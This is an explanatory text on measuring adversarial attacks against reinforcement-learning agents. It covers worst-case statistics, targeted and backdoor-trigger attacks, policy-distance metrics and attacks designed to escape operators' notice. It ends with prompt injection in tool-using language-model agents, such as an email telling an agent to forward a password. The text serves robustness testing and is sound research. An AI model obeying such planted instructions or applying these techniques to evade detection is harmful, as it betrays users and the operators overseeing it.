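Agent X ranks higher by mean and median, although an attacker who can try several settings will soon find one that ruins its performance. The study found the same pattern in five real agents under 432 PA-AD attacks, where an agent with near-total collapses ranked higher on both measures than one without any. The study therefore reports the minimum and the CVaR, which here is the average return over the worst share of attackers.

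The share of worst attackers that the CVaR covers can change which method wins. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg when the CVaR covered at most the worst 2% of attackers, and SA-Reg won for larger shares up to 10%. A small share suits tasks where one successful attack is unacceptable, while a larger one suits testers who expect ordinary attackers and can tolerate an occasional failure.

The CVaR also depends on which attackers are in the pool. If the tester adds 100 harmless attackers to agent X's test, the worst 5% becomes ten attackers, five of them harmless, and the CVaR rises from 100 to 1,550 although the agent has not changed. Adding attackers cannot raise the minimum but tends to lower it. Both figures can therefore be compared only between victims that faced the same pool.

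#### Luck in the minimum

Choosing the attacker with the lowest measured return favors lucky attackers as well as strong ones, and the resulting bias grows with the number of attackers compared. The table gives the approximate size of this bias, in standard deviations of a single episode's return, assuming that all the attackers are equally strong and their measured mean returns are roughly normally distributed.

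| Attackers tried | 10 episodes each | 50 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 432 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 2,328 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Trying more attackers makes the tester more likely to find a dangerous one, but it also increases this error. To remove the error, the tester should rerun the same trained network on fresh episodes rather than retrain it from a new seed, which would test how reliably the settings produce a strong attacker.

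The study does not describe such a rerun, but its 1,000 episodes per attacker keep the bias small. On Walker2d, Advis had a return of 2,155 under the worst attacker, with a standard deviation of 1,463 across episodes. The bias is at most about 160 points, while the gap to SA-Reg is 1,754. With 10 episodes per attacker, the bias could have reached 1,600 points, nearly the size of the gap.

### Estimating the worst reward without an attacker

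However many attackers the tester runs, a stronger one may exist, so the lowest return found is only an upper limit on the victim's true worst case. In 2021, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs no attacker, the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the paper that introduced the Radial defence. It has three steps:

1. At each step of an episode, calculate the range of values that the victim's network could give each action if an attacker changed the observation by up to ε.
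2. Rule out every action whose highest possible value is below another action's lowest possible value, because no allowed perturbation could make the victim choose it.
3. Make the victim take the remaining action with the lowest unperturbed value, and continue to the end of the episode.

Suppose the ranges in Pong are 2.0 to 3.0 for up, 2.5 to 3.5 for staying still and 0.5 to 1.8 for down, and the unperturbed values are 2.4, 2.9 and 1.1. The victim can't choose down, because the highest value for down, 1.8, is below the lowest value for staying still, 2.5. The estimate assumes that the victim moves up, which has the lower unperturbed value of the two remaining actions.

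The estimate needs little computing time and does not depend on anyone's skill at tuning. It is often too pessimistic, because the calculated ranges are wider than what real perturbations can achieve. It can also be too optimistic, because choosing the worst action one step at a time can miss a sequence in which a harmless-looking action leads to a disaster later.

A proven limit avoids both errors but can be too loose to use. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that the loss in discounted return is at most

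2M/(1 − γ)² × average shift in the victim's action probabilities

where M is the largest reward per step and the shift, measured from 0 to 1, is the largest that the allowed perturbations can cause. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000. But discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200, and the limit is informative only if the average shift is below 1%.

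Later researchers have mostly used worst-case estimates to train agents. WocaR-RL (2022) trains an extra network to predict the total future reward if an attacker always provokes the worst possible action, whereas the greedy estimate looks only one step ahead. Advis (2026) weights episodes recorded during normal training by how much more or less likely their actions would be under the worst perturbations, so it needs no extra network. Each weight is a product over all the steps, so it easily becomes extreme. If every action in a 1,000-step episode is 1% less likely under attack, the weight is about 0.00004. Advis reduces this problem by using short stretches of each episode and estimators with less variance.

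Neither estimate replaces a test with real attackers. The HalfCheetah agent whose return fell to −89 was trained with WocaR-RL alone, which optimizes for a high worst-case reward. Adding the SA-Reg penalty, which discourages the policy from changing when its observations change, raised the worst return to 4,397. The Advis researchers judged their own method by its returns against the 2,328 attackers rather than by its own estimate.

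## Judging attacks whose goal is not a lower reward

The return drop, the reward ratio and the worst return over thousands of attackers all assume that the attacker wants the victim to earn less. When the attacker wants something else, these measures can rank attacks in the wrong order. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker who minimises reward will keep the robot away from the coins but may never make it touch the bomb. Suppose there are ten coins worth a point each and the reward does not record the bomb (invented figures). An attack that traps the robot in an empty corner causes a drop of 10 points. An attack that lets it collect seven coins and then steers it into the bomb causes a drop of only 3, although the robot's owner would much prefer the empty corner.

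### Steering the victim to a chosen outcome

A targeted attack succeeds when the victim does what the attacker chose, so the natural measure is the share of episodes that end in the chosen outcome. Bai and colleagues used this measure for attacks on simulated robot arms trained to move doors, windows, drawers and faucets. In eight tests, the attacker tried to make the arm grasp an object far from its proper target. In another eight, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of its trained task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 5 cm of the attacker's goal position in the grasping tests, or within 2 to 7 cm in the others, depending on the task.

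RAT represents the target behaviour with a separate "intention policy", which it trains on pairs of short clips, each pair labelled with the clip that comes closer to what the attacker wants. An adversary then alters the victim's observations, by at most 0.1 per input, to bring the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of the intention policy. A program with access to the true reward for the target behaviour produced the labels. Human judges would be less consistent, so the results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

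The researchers compared RAT with SA-RL and PA-AD, modified to maximise reward for the target behaviour instead of minimising the victim's own reward. They ran each modified attack once with a reward learned from the same kind of labels and once with the true reward. The table averages the published success rates over the eight tasks in each group.

| Attacker | Grasping in the wrong place | Opposite task |
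|---|---|---|
| RAT | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL, true reward | 63% | 24% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| PA-AD, true reward | 1% | 23% |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 1% | 26% |
| Random noise | 0% | 1% |

RAT had the highest success rate in 14 of the 16 tests. SA-RL with the true reward won the other two, both in the grasping group, by 99% to 72.5% on one window task and by 100% to 97.5% on one drawer task. The noise row is a control for outcomes that happen without any attacker, which almost never occurred here. Some targets were still much easier than others. Every learned attacker made the arm close a drawer at least 63% of the time, so RAT's 92% on that task is not very impressive.

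A success rate is a proportion, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies to it, provided the tester knows how many independent episodes produced it. That number is unclear here. The results table describes its rates as averages over 30 episodes, but 30 episodes can only give multiples of 3.3%, and nearly all the printed rates are multiples of 0.5%. Twenty episodes from each of ten trained attackers would give multiples of 0.5%, and the training curves cover ten runs.

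The difference matters for RAT's 72.5% on the window task, which has a standard deviation of 40 points. A standard deviation that large means that most of the trained attackers nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. If it was calculated across ten attackers, the standard error is about 13 points, whereas treating 200 episodes as independent would give 3. Some of the other printed standard deviations cannot be right, such as one of zero beside a mean of 0.5%, so the 13 points is a rough figure. A second experiment in the same paper repeats one of the drawer tests with the same number of labels, and SA-RL's success rate there was 13%, compared with 26% in the main table.

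Bai and colleagues went back to measuring reward when they tested RAT against agents with defensive training. They list the mean reward of 16 defended agents under RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL, and conclude that RAT attacks such agents more strongly than the other two. RAT gave the lowest reward for only 5 of the 16, about what we would expect if the three attacks were equally strong. RAT could still have succeeded, since its purpose was to make the arm do something specific. The comparison doesn't include success rates for the chosen behaviour, which would have settled the question.

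The paper's last evidence is pictures of agents under attack. A simulated cheetah that had learned to run forwards ran backwards or did a push-up, and a two-legged robot balanced on one foot. The pictures show that the attack can cause such behaviour, but not how often it does.

### Planted triggers

An attacker who can corrupt the victim's training may teach the victim to behave normally until a signal appears, such as a small patch in the corner of the screen. Three of the measures that Ilahi and colleagues list suit this kind of attack.

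The performance gap is the difference in return between a normally trained agent and the corrupted one. The tester should measure it with and without the trigger. The attacker needs the gap to be close to zero without the trigger. A large gap with the trigger is a sign of success only if the attacker wants a lower reward. The backdoored agent in the 2025 study PNAct earned slightly more reward with the trigger present, while breaking its safety limits.

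The share of target actions is the percentage of triggered steps on which the victim takes the action the attacker chose. It needs a baseline too. If the target action in Pong is "up", a normal agent might choose it on a third of all steps, so a share of 40% would be a weak result and 95% a strong one. The best baseline is the share for a normal agent that sees the same trigger.

Time to failure is the number of consecutive steps the trigger must stay on before the victim fails completely. The tester should define "failure" before the runs. Time to failure depends on when the trigger starts, because a Pong agent can survive longer if the ball has just left its paddle. The tester should therefore start the trigger at many different points. Some games may never end in failure, so the tester should report the share of games that failed along with the average time to failure. For example, if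 the victim fails after about 10 steps in four games and is still playing after 200 steps in the other six, the average over the failures alone is about 10 steps.

### Counting changed decisions

Some researchers measure how often an attack changes the victim's decisions. Guo and colleagues report the action-flip rate, the share of steps on which the victim's preferred action differs from the one it would prefer with unaltered observations. For agents with continuous controls, such as the force on each joint, almost any disturbance alters the action slightly, so a step counts as a flip only if the changes to all the controls add up to more than a small threshold.

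Comparing preferred actions avoids mistaking a policy's own randomness for an effect of the attack. A Pong policy that moves up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3 will give two different actions in 42% of paired draws even when the observation is unchanged. A tester who compared sampled actions would have to subtract that background rate.

The flip rate is a poor predictor of lost reward across different tasks. The table shows some of the strongest attacks that Guo and colleagues found, with the drop in reward calculated with their formula.

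| Task | Flip rate | Normalised reward drop |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| Robot arm, easy reaching | 0.943 | 0.139 |
| Two-legged robot, standing | 0.919 | 0.149 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 0.457 | 0.000 |
| Two-link acrobot, swing-up | 0.328 | 0.986 |
| Pong | 0.322 | 1.971 |

Pong had the lowest flip rate of the 26 Atari games but the second-largest drop in reward. Across the 20 simulated control tasks, flip rate and drop in reward have a correlation of about −0.15. A standing robot can probably stay upright with many different combinations of joint forces, while an acrobot that pushes at the wrong moment loses its swing.

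The definition also tends to give higher flip rates for robots with many joints, because small changes to many controls easily add up to more than the threshold. The six control tasks with a single motor have an average flip rate of 0.60, and the other fourteen average 0.89. A difference in flip rate between a pendulum and a four-legged robot is therefore partly due to their different numbers of motors.

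The flip rate works better for comparing attacks on the same victims. Guo and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on all 26 Atari games. In one set of runs, the average flip rates were 0.25, 0.61, 0.65 and 0.76, and the corresponding drops were 0.33, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.82. An attack that changes few of an agent's actions is usually a weak attack on that agent, though Pong is an exception.

#### Distances between policies

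The flip rate ignores how much the action probabilities changed. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, use the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares all the probabilities at once. If p(a) is the probability of action a with the true observation and q(a) its probability with the altered one, the distance is

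−ln Σ √(p(a) × q(a))

The sum runs over all actions, and becomes an integral when the actions are continuous. The distance is 0 for identical policies and grows without limit as they stop overlapping.

Suppose an attack changes the probabilities of up and down in Pong from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7. The distance is 0.087, and the agent's preferred action changes from up to down. Another attack changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.45. The distance is 0.088, but the agent still prefers up. The flip rate counts only the first change, although the two distances are nearly equal.

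Duan and colleagues used the distance to build an attack that searches for the altered observation that moves the victim's whole action distribution furthest. Earlier methods sample one action and push the victim away from it, which may achieve little if the victim can take a nearly identical action instead. They tested their attack on simulated cars in three navigation tasks and averaged the reward over 1,000 episodes.

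| Task | No attack | Best earlier attack | Attack on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

The study reports a reward drop 18.67% larger than the best earlier attack's. This figure is the average of 44.7% on the Button task and 6.5% and 4.8% on the other two, where the advantage is small. The study judges success entirely by reward and does not list the distances that each attack achieved. It is therefore evidence that maximising the distance is a good way to find damaging perturbations, but not that the distance could replace reward as a score.

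If the allowed perturbations can barely change the action probabilities at any step, this small policy distance limits how much return the agent can lose. A large distance does not guarantee any loss, because the new actions may be just as good as the old ones.

#### The trader whose output changed least

The trading study gives the clearest case of a policy measure and reward moving apart. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* averages the following quantity over the steps of an episode:

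|π(a | S) − π(â | Ŝ)| / π(a | S)

Here a is the action that the victim takes in the unattacked market state S, â is its action in the state Ŝ that includes the adversary's orders, and π gives the probability of each. The industrial trader in the second market had the smallest average change, 16.2%, but the largest fall in mean reward, from 0.919 to −1.094. The baseline trader in the same market had the largest change, 47.3%, and its reward fell by 1.411.

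The industrial trader may have used a different reward scale, which would make the comparison between traders unreliable. But within that trader's own results, the smallest change in output also accompanied the largest loss. Its output changed by 22.1%, 16.2% and 25.3% in the three markets, and its reward fell by 0.889, 2.013 and 1.291 respectively. Three markets are too few to establish a trend.

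Part of the explanation may lie in the formula, which compares the probabilities of two possibly different actions. Suppose the victim would buy with probability 0.6, hold with 0.3 and sell with 0.1. If the attack swaps the probabilities of buying and selling, the victim sells. The formula gives |0.6 − 0.6|/0.6 = 0%, although the victim has reversed its trade. If the attack instead raises the probability of buying from 0.5 to 0.9, the formula gives 80%, although the victim still buys. The adversary's training reward included the numerator of this fraction, so a tester should be careful about treating a high value as independent evidence that the attack worked.

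The study also found that between 10% and 18% of each victim's loss came from trading directly with the adversary. The researchers conclude that the adversary did most of its damage by showing the victim unfamiliar orders. That is plausible, but the adversary's orders also move prices, which would reduce the victim's profits even if the victim made the same decisions. Replaying the trades the victim made without the attack in the attacked market would separate the two effects.

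### When a small return drop is part of the design

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe attacks for use in training that deliberately leave the agent able to earn some reward. An agent gets no useful feedback from an attacker that is too strong and learns little from one that is too weak. For instance, a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge can still recover if it is blinded on open ground, but blinding it on the bridge makes the task impossible.

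Their attacks must satisfy a condition at every step:

best return possible under the attack ≥ W + α(N* − W)

N* is the best return possible without an attacker, W is the best return possible under the worst attack the budget allows, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If N* is 5,000, W is 1,000 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 3,400 must remain possible. The condition applies only to a policy that has adapted to the attack, so a fixed victim can fall well below 3,400. Nobody can compute the best policy for large problems, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in training instead.

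They tested the idea on one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, with altered observations and three training seeds per setting. With a fixed victim, lower values of α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then trained agents against the attacks and measured each agent's return over a range of perturbation sizes. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave the most robust agents, and 0.6 was the best. Ranking the attacks by return drop would have put α = 0 first, even though training against it did not give the most robust agents. The relevant measures are whether the reward floor held and how the agent performed after training.

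Schott and colleagues also warn that their attacks can make an agent perceive normal conditions while an attacker is perturbing it, which someone could exploit to deceive. An attacker who also wants to keep the operator from noticing has to show that the return did not fall much, and a non-significant test does not prove that.

The tester can instead choose the largest drop in mean return that an operator would overlook and require the whole 95% interval for the drop to lie below it. Suppose a Pong agent's returns have a standard deviation of 5 points with and without the attacker, and the limit is 2 points. If the attack doesn't change the mean return, the tester needs about 98 episodes with the attacker and 98 without for an 80% chance of passing this check. Passing only shows that the attack is hard to notice in the score. The tester still needs to measure, from the same episodes, how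 often the attacker achieves its actual aim, such as a planted action or a leaked position.

### Collisions and other safety counts

Reward often leaves out the harm that people care about most. Duan and colleagues took their three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of environments in which the car also has to avoid hazards or stay inside a boundary. The environments record violations as a cost, separately from reward, but the study reports only the reward. When the average reward in the Circle task falls from 42.1 to 33.4, the car may have slowed down or left the track, and only the cost would show which.

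An attack's effect on collisions can look very different per episode and per step. Suppose an unattacked car has 2 collisions in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and an attacked car has 6 in 100 episodes that last only 200 steps because the attack ends them early (invented figures). The attacked car's collision rate is three times higher per episode and fifteen times higher per step. The rate per episode measures how often a journey ends badly, and the rate per step measures how dangerous each moment of driving has become. If every collision ends its episode, the count per episode can't exceed one, and a more aggressive attack may show up only as earlier crashes.

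Serious failures are also rare, so a count of zero is weak evidence of safety. With no collisions in 100 attacked episodes, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows a true rate of up to 3.6%. The tester should also record how bad each collision was, since a scraped kerb and a struck pedestrian each add one to the count.

### Language-model agents that use tools

Attackers can also target agents that run on a language model and use tools such as email or a bank account, which Bai and colleagues name as an important next subject for targeted attacks. Attackers often hide an instruction in something the agent reads, for example an email telling it to forward a password. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo report three rates: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it completes the attacker's task. If these rates were 80%, 78%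 and 30%, the attack would have barely reduced the agent's performance on the user's tasks, yet the agent would have carried out the attacker's task in 30% of cases. An agent with rates of 10%, 9% and 1% would look much safer, but it may be too weak to carry out anyone's instructions.
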